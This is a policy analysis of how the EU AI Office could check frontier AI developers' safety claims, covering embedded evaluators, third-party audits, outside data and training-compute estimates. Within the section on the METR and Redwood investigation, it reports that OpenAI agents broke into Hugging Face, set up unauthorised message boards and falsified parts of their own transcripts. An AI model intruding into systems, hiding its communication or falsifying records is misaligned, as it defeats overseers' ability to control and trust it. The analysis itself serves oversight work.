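Martino Lena also points out that access doesn't reveal which results depend on a judgement. In some tests of Astra's capabilities, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done the task. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 35 and refuses 25. Its score is 65% under OpenAI's rule and 40% if refusals count as failures. OpenAI chose the more cautious rule and disclosed it, but an official who compared this score with another company's could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the judgements developers have to make and require them to state what they decided on each. Officials still couldn't be sure that an answer was true, but they could see when a developer hadn't given one.

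The AI Office may also lack the legal power to test some models. How far the Act covers unreleased models is disputed. Under a narrow reading, the Office could test the models a developer sells but couldn't demand access to a stronger one that the developer keeps for its own use. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the summer's break-ins as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but even if that argument succeeded, officials wouldn't necessarily gain the right to test the models involved.

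### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer for an extended period, with access similar to its staff's. They could notice things that a questionnaire or a two-week test would miss, such as an evaluation the company abandoned after a bad first result, or an engineer's warning that never reached management. The developer also couldn't prepare for each check as it could for a visit, because the evaluator would already be there.

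Placing evaluators inside AI companies works only if they are free to choose what to examine and to report to the authority without the company's approval. A foreign authority may also need permission from the developer's home government, as it would have under the US export controls of June 2026. The AI Act doesn't clearly provide for a permanent presence. Article 92 can give officials the same access as an employee, but that access is for a particular evaluation and on terms set out in a decision.

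The AI Office is exploring embedded evaluations, in which evaluators work inside AI companies. The European Commission's *European AI Office workshop on embedded evaluations of GPAI models* is a form for a workshop on models with systemic risk, and one section covers respondents' experience of risk evaluations. The form doesn't indicate that the office has decided to adopt the practice.

Hungary wants to go much further, and in October 2026 it circulated an informal paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. They would take part in a company's development and testing of a model, assess its risks, and slow or stop its development if they judged it too dangerous. The Hungarian science minister, Zoltán Tanács, promoted the plan at a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December (Bede, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*). The power to stop development would make the experts harder to ignore,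 but it would also give a company's staff a strong reason to be careful about what they said in front of the experts.

Tanács noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just made similar proposals. Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators in September, within days of the company withholding Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed legislation that would place evaluators in all frontier laboratories, require risk assessments and let the government block risky training. Companies rarely ask for this kind of regulation, and one with a great deal to hide would be less likely to. But Tanács argued that voluntary commitments aren't enough, and the Mythos 5.1 episode supports his argument.

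If the evaluators reported only to the company or to the US government, the AI Office would still depend on someone else's summary. Evaluators can also miss things if managers hold the important discussion in another meeting, or give them access to the product team but not to the researchers training the next model. After a year of working alongside the company's staff, evaluators may come to share their assumptions or hope for a job there, as the moves from the British government to OpenAI suggest. Rotating evaluators and delaying any later employment at the company would reduce this risk, but rotation would remove people just as they have learned how the company works.

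### Security and confidentiality

Developers have a serious security objection to deep access. Anyone who can copy a model's weights can take the whole product, and a hostile state might find it easier to hack an evaluator than the company. Switching off logs increases the risk of theft, because companies use logs to detect it. The Commission can reply that it may ask only for access suited to the evaluation, and that many tests don't require the weights. When testers do need them, they could work on the developer's machines, so that the weights never leave the building. The developer could also keep recording how much data leaves those machines without recording the test questions. These measures would meet most of the objection, though the two sides would have to agree on the details before an urgent test.

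The other objection concerns commercial secrets. Outside experts who test a model for the Commission must keep what they learn confidential and maintain suitable security. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Developers can raise concerns about an expert's independence, and the Commission can dismiss experts who fail to protect confidential information. Developers sensibly have no veto, because they could use it to reject the most capable testers. But many of the people best able to test frontier models have recently worked for a developer, so the Commission may have to choose between expertise and independence.

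In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can also set a deadline for a company to explain, document by document, why information is confidential. If the company misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. These rules govern what the Commission can pass on to others, so a company can't use confidentiality as a reason to keep documents from the Commission itself.

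### Who would do the checking

The AI Office had 145 staff at the end of July 2026, including 38 in its safety team and 34 in its compliance team, according to a Commission official quoted in Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* puts the safety team at 36, while Virkkunen said in June that it had over 40. McNeil reports that the office is adding 38 people, but according to Soares, the Commission has only proposed these posts, and they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

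Suppose one specialist needs two weeks to check a claim properly. Checking 30 claims for each of ten models would then take 600 weeks of work, or about a third of what the safety team can do in a year. Checking ten claims per model would take about an eighth. The team could do either, but it also has to read Model Reports, follow up incidents and prepare cases, and developers release new models every few months. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies developing the most capable models. Choosing companies by risk has the same drawback as choosing claims by risk, so the office would still need to check some of the others at random.

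## Audits by third parties and who pays for them

Governments that lack the staff to check developers' claims can leave some of the checking to auditors. An attestation is an independent party's statement that it has examined a claim and found it accurate. Its value depends on how often the auditor would refuse to give it.

In the earlier example, a developer's reassuring report lowered an official's estimate of the chance that a model was dangerous only from 30% to 18%, because developers would send the same report about half of dangerous models. If the report is also signed by an auditor who approves every true report but rejects four in five false ones, the official's estimate should fall to about 4%. It should fall to 10% if the auditor rejects only half of the false reports, and stay at 18% if the auditor signs whatever the client sends.

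### How a client can shape an honest audit

Suppose a developer says that its safeguards block 98% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and hires an auditor to confirm it. They first agree on the audit's scope, meaning which model it will cover, over what period, and which questions it will answer. The developer then gives the auditor access to the product that customers use, and perhaps also to the logs of its own tests. The auditor gathers evidence, for instance by repeating 500 of the requests, and writes an opinion. This could be as weak as "we found nothing that contradicts the claim" or as strong as "we repeated the tests and got the same result". Finally, someone decides whether to publish the opinion in full, publish a summary or keep it private.

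A developer can influence an audit's result even if every statement in the report is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an auditor may correctly find a company's main product well controlled but miss a riskier model that the company uses internally. An audit opinion can also go out of date within days if the company changes the filters around the model.

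Paying for the audit gives the developer further influence, because an auditor that hopes for more work has a reason to interpret ambiguous evidence in the developer's favour. The developer can also consult several auditors and choose one that approves. If each honest auditor has an independent 30% chance of approving a weak safeguard, a developer that consults four in confidence has a 76% chance of finding at least one that approves.

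### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether these arrangements matter comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the audit rules for some plants and measured the effect on the audits and the pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, a court order had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimneys, and reported to the state regulator. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. The regulator could close plants that exceeded pollution limits. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant,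 the most common type in the study. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
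- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the auditor's fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely its readings matched the back-checks.

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants that were still under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. In the back-checks, 59% of them were above it. Auditors had tended to report readings just under the limit, which showed compliance without looking suspiciously good.

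| Result | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new rules therefore eliminated about 80% of the false reports of compliance, though some auditors were clearly still shading their figures.

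About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than plants under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The exact size is uncertain because a few very dirty plants under the old rules affect the average. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

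Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because plants just over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the plant was less than 50% over.

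### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment shows that the package worked, but it included too few plants to test each part separately, so the evidence on the individual parts is weaker.

Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped. The payments began only in the second year, and the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the existing trend. The timing fits well, though something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks helped, since auditors under the old rules reported more accurately after one of their clients had received a surprise back-check.

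Higher fees alone probably did little to make auditors more honest. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants under the new rules. If the extra income had made them more honest, they should have become more honest at plants under both sets of rules. The comparison also makes it unlikely that the new rules worked only by attracting better auditors.

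The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either random assignment or central payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants can choose whom to hire, an auditor still gains from a reputation for leniency even when it faces back-checks, and an auditor that the plant didn't choose can still take a bribe or skip the measurements if nobody checks its work.

A government could copy much of this for AI, but there are few frontier developers and not many more qualified auditors, so random assignment would be less random in practice. Back-checks also work only for things that two people can measure in the same way. A second auditor could repeat a test of a model's hacking ability, but would struggle to back-check an opinion that a company has a sound safety culture.

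### What each level of AI audit lets a reader believe

Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" to mean outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. They concluded that it did not yet exist in December 2025. Most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users, and the few with more worked under private contracts that gave developers substantial influence over timing, scope and publication.

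They propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much an audit can rule out. The costs below are their loose estimates.

| Level | What the auditor does | What a reader can believe | What could still be wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Tests one system for weeks or a few months, with some internal documents | Standard tests revealed no glaring problem in that system | Abilities that need skilled prompting; practice that differs from the documents; other models; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
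| 2, moderate | Spends months reading records, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's tests | The company ran the sampled tests as described and followed its own procedures in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Monitors the whole company for years, with full access to its models | The company has hidden no major training run, and most corner-cutting would have come to light | Deception that also defeats the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
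| 4, very high | Adds several independent teams, surprise inspections, and checks on hardware and tamper-evident records | The company complied, even if it was determined to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

Levels 1 and 2 assume that the company isn't actively deceiving its auditor, so neither can deal with a serious effort to hide something. Level 2 should still catch a developer that publishes only its favourable test results, provided the auditor samples the right tests. The proposal recommends Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It said that Levels 3 and 4 might become feasible during 2027 if investment started soon. Until then, a foreign government that suspects deliberate concealment can't confirm or rule it out by asking for an audit.

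Under the proposal, someone other than the developer must pay for the audit only from Level 3 upward. The results from Gujarat suggest that this requirement should start at a lower level, since auditors there misreported even simple measurements when the plants hired and paid them. Many of the proposal's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in wider demand for audits. But they openly acknowledge that a Level 1 audit proves little.

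### The METR and Redwood investigation

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR to investigate, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

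The two sides agreed on seven questions on 29 July, including what instructions the agents had received and whether they had concealed their actions. OpenAI had asked for one of the seven, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. It also set the dates in scope, from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the agent transcripts that the investigators read were from 7 July or later. (In his own summary, Greenblatt (2026) gives 7 to 13 July as the period OpenAI defined.)

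The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether OpenAI had investigated properly. The investigators published their report on 26 August. Nine days later, outside researchers and Reuters exposed the agents' posts on the German wiki. The report could be entirely right about the week it covered and still leave readers unaware of these posts. The investigators did include a hint in a footnote, where they wrote that several OpenAI researchers had told them the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

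The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, four more than planned. They couldn't question the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask the company for data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how complete this set was, the investigators picked messages at random from the agents' main message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

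OpenAI then used a simpler, broader search to select about 1,200 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set, and gave them to the investigators. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them. The extra records also changed their findings, because they revealed that agents had managed to falsify parts of their own transcripts. Other auditors could test for completeness in the same way whenever they have one record that the client didn't select.

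There was so much material that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to read most of it. They acknowledge that it made errors and that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception.

An auditor that takes no money from a company can still depend on it for access. METR took no fee, but the investigators used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing.

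A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI controlled access and redactions. In a letter to OpenAI, Blumenthal (2026), a US senator who wants mandatory independent audits, asked whether the company had refused the investigators any information. The commenter's verdict seems too harsh, since the investigators disclosed these limits and published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. But they didn't attest to OpenAI's account of the incident, because they hadn't seen it before publication and checking it was outside their scope. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* credits other outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, with validating its key findings.

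### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Illinois is the first US state to require audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the annual audits begin in 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer hires the auditor, whose report must describe how far the developer complied with the law's safety framework requirements (DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, though Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer may impose security and confidentiality rules. The public gets a "high-level summary" within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislators had included a similar requirement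 in the RAISE Act, but that it was dropped during negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require annual audits nationally. The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need an assessment by a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The department could revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate protections, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The bill was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

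The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both bar the developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. But the FRONTIER Act expressly lets developers pay their auditors, so an auditor with no shares in its client could still want the client to hire it again. The threat of losing a licence may not be enough to keep such an auditor honest. Gujarat's auditors faced the same threat and still filed false reports, because hardly anyone checked their work.

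AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes the same objection to licensed verifiers and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risks loses its own money, so it has a reason to inspect carefully. This is an advantage over an auditor that gets the same fee whether it is right or wrong.

But insurers care only about losses they would have to cover. Suppose a disaster would cause $50 billion in harm and has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, but the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million. It would have little financial reason to demand safety measures that cost more than $10 million a year, even if they prevented the disaster. A foreign government would also need to see the insurer's findings, because it could learn very little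 from a premium about what is wrong with a model.

| Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Illinois law, with audits from 2028; FRONTIER Act pending | The auditor wants the developer to hire it again |
| Developer, among licensed verifiers | Developer | FRONTIER Act pending; Connecticut pilot with up to five verifiers; Virginia study; California's SB 813 failed in 2026 | The same, unless someone checks the verifiers |
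| Government or another neutral body | Central fund | Tested in Gujarat, but not part of any of these AI laws or bills | Few qualified auditors; the government may have its own interests |
| Insurer | Developer, through its premium | Proposal | The insurer's loss stops at the policy limit |

In the design with the best evidence behind it, developers pay a levy into a central fund and a neutral body assigns the auditors. But a foreign authority might not trust an auditor that the developer's home government chose, especially if that government wanted its companies to dominate the market.

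### How US inspectors got into Chinese audit firms' files

An authority that relies on an audit from another country has to trust an auditor it may not be able to supervise. American financial regulators had this problem with China for more than a decade. US law requires firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges to open their working papers to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors. These papers record what the auditor examined and why it reached its opinion. China cited national security and state secrets to keep the board from fully inspecting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong.

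In December 2020, Congress passed a law that would ban trading in a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board couldn't inspect its auditor for three years in a row. More than 150 Chinese companies faced a possible ban. In August 2022, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Two weeks later, the Chinese authorities signed an agreement that let the board choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers and interview the firms' staff.

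More than 30 of the board's staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn examining eight audits, four by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and four by PwC's Hong Kong firm. In May 2023 the board reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight, compared with about 40% of the audits it had reviewed worldwide in 2022. A deficiency of this kind means the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion; the client's accounts may still be accurate. The sample was small, the board chooses audits partly by risk, and it said first inspections in other countries had produced similar results. Still, investors had relied for years on opinions from firms that American inspectors had been unable to check.

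The threat probably worked because Chinese companies wanted American capital and the law left regulators little room to give way. The agreement also gave the Americans the right to choose the files. If the Chinese authorities had chosen the eight audits, the inspectors would have learned much less.

### The PIP breast implants

A client can also mislead a certifier whose certificates are legally valid in other countries. Under EU rules, a medical device manufacturer can hire an approved private certifier from any member state, and the certificate lets it sell throughout the EU. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland.

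PIP had permission to use a medical-grade silicone gel but filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial one. According to a 2017 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, and in that period it never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the visits. French inspectors discovered it in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

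PIP had deceived TÜV Rheinland, as the certifier said. TÜV Rheinland's job was mainly to assess PIP's quality system and product design, and the design documents described the approved gel. A patient who sued the certifier argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that it was using a different gel. The court held that certifiers had no duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records unless they had evidence that a device might not comply. EU law now requires certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

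An AI developer that gave its auditor a safer model than the one it sells would be doing much the same as PIP. The auditor could test the version that customers use, and could also compare the developer's claims with records the developer keeps for other purposes, such as its computing bills.

### When one country could rely on another's audit

Suppose in 2028 an American developer sends the European AI Office its Illinois audit to support a Model Report. Officials would need the full report, with a list of the models and questions the auditor left out, because the public summary would be of little use. They would also need the contract, to see who chose the auditor, what other work the auditor does for the developer and what the developer could delete.

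Even then, they would be trusting an auditor they couldn't supervise. To rely on the audit, they would need the right that the American inspectors gained in Hong Kong, to choose some of an auditor's files and read the complete working papers. The AI Office's formal requests for information go to developers, so it may have no direct way to demand papers that only the auditor holds. It could instead give weight only to audits whose contracts let officials see the papers. It could also use its power to test models to back-check the auditor, repeating a random fifth of the auditor's tests without saying in advance which ones.

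The US government could still block access to the papers if they contained classified findings or export-controlled technology. The EU could threaten to keep the developer's models off its market, as the US threatened to delist Chinese companies, but a model is probably harder to replace than shares in a Chinese company. If the US blocked access, the AI Office could use the audit to decide what to test, but it shouldn't accept the audit in place of its own tests.

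## Checking reports against independent data and insiders' accounts

An auditor usually sees only what the developer agrees to show. Officials can also cross-check the developer's report against data that the developer didn't produce or doesn't control. Errors in that data should be unrelated to the developer's own errors. A newspaper article that repeats a company's press release doesn't meet this second condition, even though the company didn't write the article.

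In the earlier example, a developer's reassuring report lowered an official's estimate of the chance that a model was dangerous from 30% to 18%. Suppose an outside source also reassures her, as it would for 95% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones. If its mistakes are unrelated to the developer's, her estimate should fall to about 7%. If the source only repeats what the developer told it, her estimate should stay at 18%.

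### Danish taxpayers and their employers

Tax research offers the best measurement of how much outside records affect the accuracy of self-reports. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, half of whom the tax authority picked at random for a thorough audit. Danish employers, banks and pension funds tell the authority directly what they pay people. Taxpayers left out well under 1% of the income that these third parties reported, but more than a third of the income that no third party reported, such as earnings from self-employment. Total evasion was small because third parties reported about 95% of income.

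The following year, the authority sent some taxpayers letters threatening an audit. The letters raised self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was little left to correct. The audits may have missed some collusion, since an employer who pays cash wages off the books leaves no record. But most Danes evidently reported their wages honestly at least partly because the authority already knew the figure.

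Checking one figure against third-party records can also lead to misreporting of others that are harder to check. Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal studied firms in Ecuador after the tax authority told them that their declared revenue was lower than third-party records implied. Firms that amended their returns declared more revenue but also more costs, which offset almost all of the increase. An AI developer whose computing power is easy to check might similarly report it accurately but distort its test results.

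### The CFC-11 that no country had reported

Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, governments report their own countries' production of banned gases. Reported production of one of these gases, CFC-11, had been close to zero since 2006. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that the gas was disappearing from the atmosphere too slowly to fit those reports. Global emissions had apparently risen by about a quarter since 2012, but the measurements couldn't show which country was responsible.

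Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the rise in emissions to eastern China. According to Dialogue Earth, they combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with computer models that used weather data to simulate how pollution plumes travel. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Nature Asia says the probable cause was new, unreported production and use.

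Investigators on the ground had reached much the same conclusion. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* describes the campaign group's 2018 inquiry, which found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese foam makers. The Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants, and by 2019 emissions from the region had returned to their pre-2013 level.

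This was a slow and incomplete success for independent data. Identifying the region took about six years from the start of the rise, which would be far too slow for AI. Eastern China accounted for only 40–60% of the global rise, or perhaps somewhat more. Nobody could confidently locate the source of the rest, partly because the monitoring network had gaps (The Conversation, 2019).

### Outside records on AI

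Training a large model leaves physical and commercial traces, much as making CFC-11 does, but an internal test of whether the model can help build a weapon leaves almost none.

| Source | What it can test | Precision | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and customs records | How many AI chips a company or country could have | Fair for total sales, poor for one developer | Rented and resold chips |
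| Power use and satellite images | The capacity of a data centre | Usually within a factor of 1.4 for power | Who uses the site, and for what |
| Cloud providers' records | The size and dates of a training run | Potentially very high | Developers' own data centres |
| Independent benchmark tests | What a released model can do | A few points on a common index | Unreleased models |
| Incident databases | Whether a report omits a publicly known event | Depends on press coverage | Events nobody made public |
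| Victims' reports | When a break-in happened and what it damaged | High if the victim kept logs | Whose model was responsible |
| What the company told another authority | Whether its accounts agree | High if both use the same definitions | The same falsehood told twice |

Chip sales mainly set an upper limit on how much computing power a developer could have. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power equalled that of 2 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. The estimate doesn't show how many chips went to any one developer. A European authority's own customs records would be even less useful, because most American developers' chips never enter the EU.

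Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its staff use satellite images to recognise AI data centres by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. They count the cooling units and fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can use. They check these estimates against building permits and company statements. For OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, six sources put the power capacity of each building between 139 and 190 megawatts.

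Epoch AI thinks 80% of its estimates of computing equipment's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Some of its errors have been larger, as when it first put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because it had misidentified the type of cooling. Its database covers about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%.

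An authority can use these methods without the consent of the developer or its home government. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page listed a new report on a Huawei site in China, which European inspectors would have little chance of entering. But satellite images can't show whether the computers inside are training a model or answering customers' questions, and rental agreements are often secret.

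Cloud providers know much more, because they bill for the chips a customer uses. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggests that providers could verify a customer's usage without revealing proprietary details, for instance by confirming that a developer used at least 20 million chip-hours between March and May. This works badly for Google, which is its own cloud provider. Amazon and Google both sell computing power to Anthropic and own part of it, so their confirmation would be less independent than it looks. As with auditors' papers, the AI Office may have no direct way to demand a cloud provider's records.

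### Estimating a model's training compute

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met, or will meet, the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. Outsiders can estimate whether a model has crossed the threshold from the number of chips, the length of the training run, the chips' top speed and utilisation, which is the share of that speed they achieve in practice:

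operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Suppose satellite images suggest that the computers at a site can use 29 megawatts. An H100 chip needs about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and networking, so the site could hold about 20,000 of them. Each H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in the 8-bit number format that most frontier developers probably use for training, or half as many in the older 16-bit format. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical utilisation for large training runs. Outside analysts have to guess the length of the run unless the developer or an insider reveals it.

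| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 14,000 | 20,000 | 28,000 |
| Days of training | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Number format | 16-bit | 8-bit | 8-bit |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Operations | 1.1 × 10^25 | 8.2 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |

Even the low estimate is just over the threshold, but it assumes the developer used the whole site for one model. If half the chips were used to serve customers, the low estimate would fall to about 5 × 10^24, and the developer could truthfully say it had nothing to report.

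Epoch AI gives each of its estimates one of three error ranges. If a developer reports the main details, the true figure should be within a factor of 3 of the estimate 90% of the time. The range widens to a factor of 10 if important details are ambiguous, and to 31 if the estimate is mostly guesswork. Around the central figure above, the first range stays above the threshold, but the other two extend below it. An official could reasonably ask this developer why it hadn't notified the Commission, but couldn't prove with outside data that it should have.

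The test is much easier for the largest developers. At the central settings, 20,000 H100s would perform 10^25 operations in about a week, and the biggest sites have many times that computing power.

### Anthropic's correction

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute used to train the company's models had typically been too high. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations.

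One estimate of training compute may have been about four times too high. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov wrote that he had estimated the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations. He now thinks Anthropic used roughly half as many chips as he had assumed, and the 16-bit format instead of the faster 8-bit one, which lowers his estimate to about 7.5 × 10^25. He also thinks the company's larger Mythos and Fable models may still have exceeded 10^26.

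An error of this size isn't surprising for an estimate built mostly on assumptions. Its direction matters more, because errors that mostly go the same way suggest a flaw in the methods. For example, some outsiders estimate compute from a model's benchmark scores, and they will guess too high if the developer has found a more efficient way to train.

The correction makes little difference under the EU's threshold, since 7.5 × 10^25 is still well above 10^25. It matters more in California, where SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall outside that definition. Anthropic therefore has some incentive to report a low figure, though it has published safety reports on models whether or not the law required them.

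Kaplan's statement is also a self-report, and outsiders can't yet verify it. Nesov revised his estimate in response to it, so their agreement shouldn't make anyone more confident in either. The AI Office could ask Anthropic for the chip-hours behind the claim and compare them with the bills from Anthropic's cloud providers. It would also have to decide which compute counts, since developers use compute on auxiliary models as well as the main one. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, treats this question as a case study in its report on measuring training compute.

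Even a perfectly accurate figure would show only how much compute a developer used. If developers can now build frontier models with fewer than 10^26 operations, officials can infer less about a model's abilities from its compute than they could a few years ago.

### Testing released models

Independent benchmarks measure those abilities more directly. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. It gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4.

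An index like this could test a claim that a model's capabilities haven't materially changed. When they haven't, OpenAI doesn't update the Model Report that the AI Office reads. If independent testers found that an updated model had gained ten points, officials would have a good reason to ask why OpenAI hadn't updated the report. A gain of two points would be within the index's uncertainty and show very little.

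A general index reveals little about particular dangers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report on the evaluator METR's own tests of public models and find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Outside testers usually can't examine unreleased models.

### Incident databases and victims

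Incident databases are often less independent than they look. The OECD's monitor collects news articles about AI incidents and uses AI to summarise and classify them. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* repeats that the July breach exposed no customer data. That claim presumably came from the companies, so repeating it doesn't confirm their account.

The entry also classes the breach as disruption of critical infrastructure, which can have a shorter deadline than a cybersecurity breach under the EU's Code of Practice. An official who trusted the label could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had reported late. (The OECD warns that the monitor's entries don't represent its official views.)

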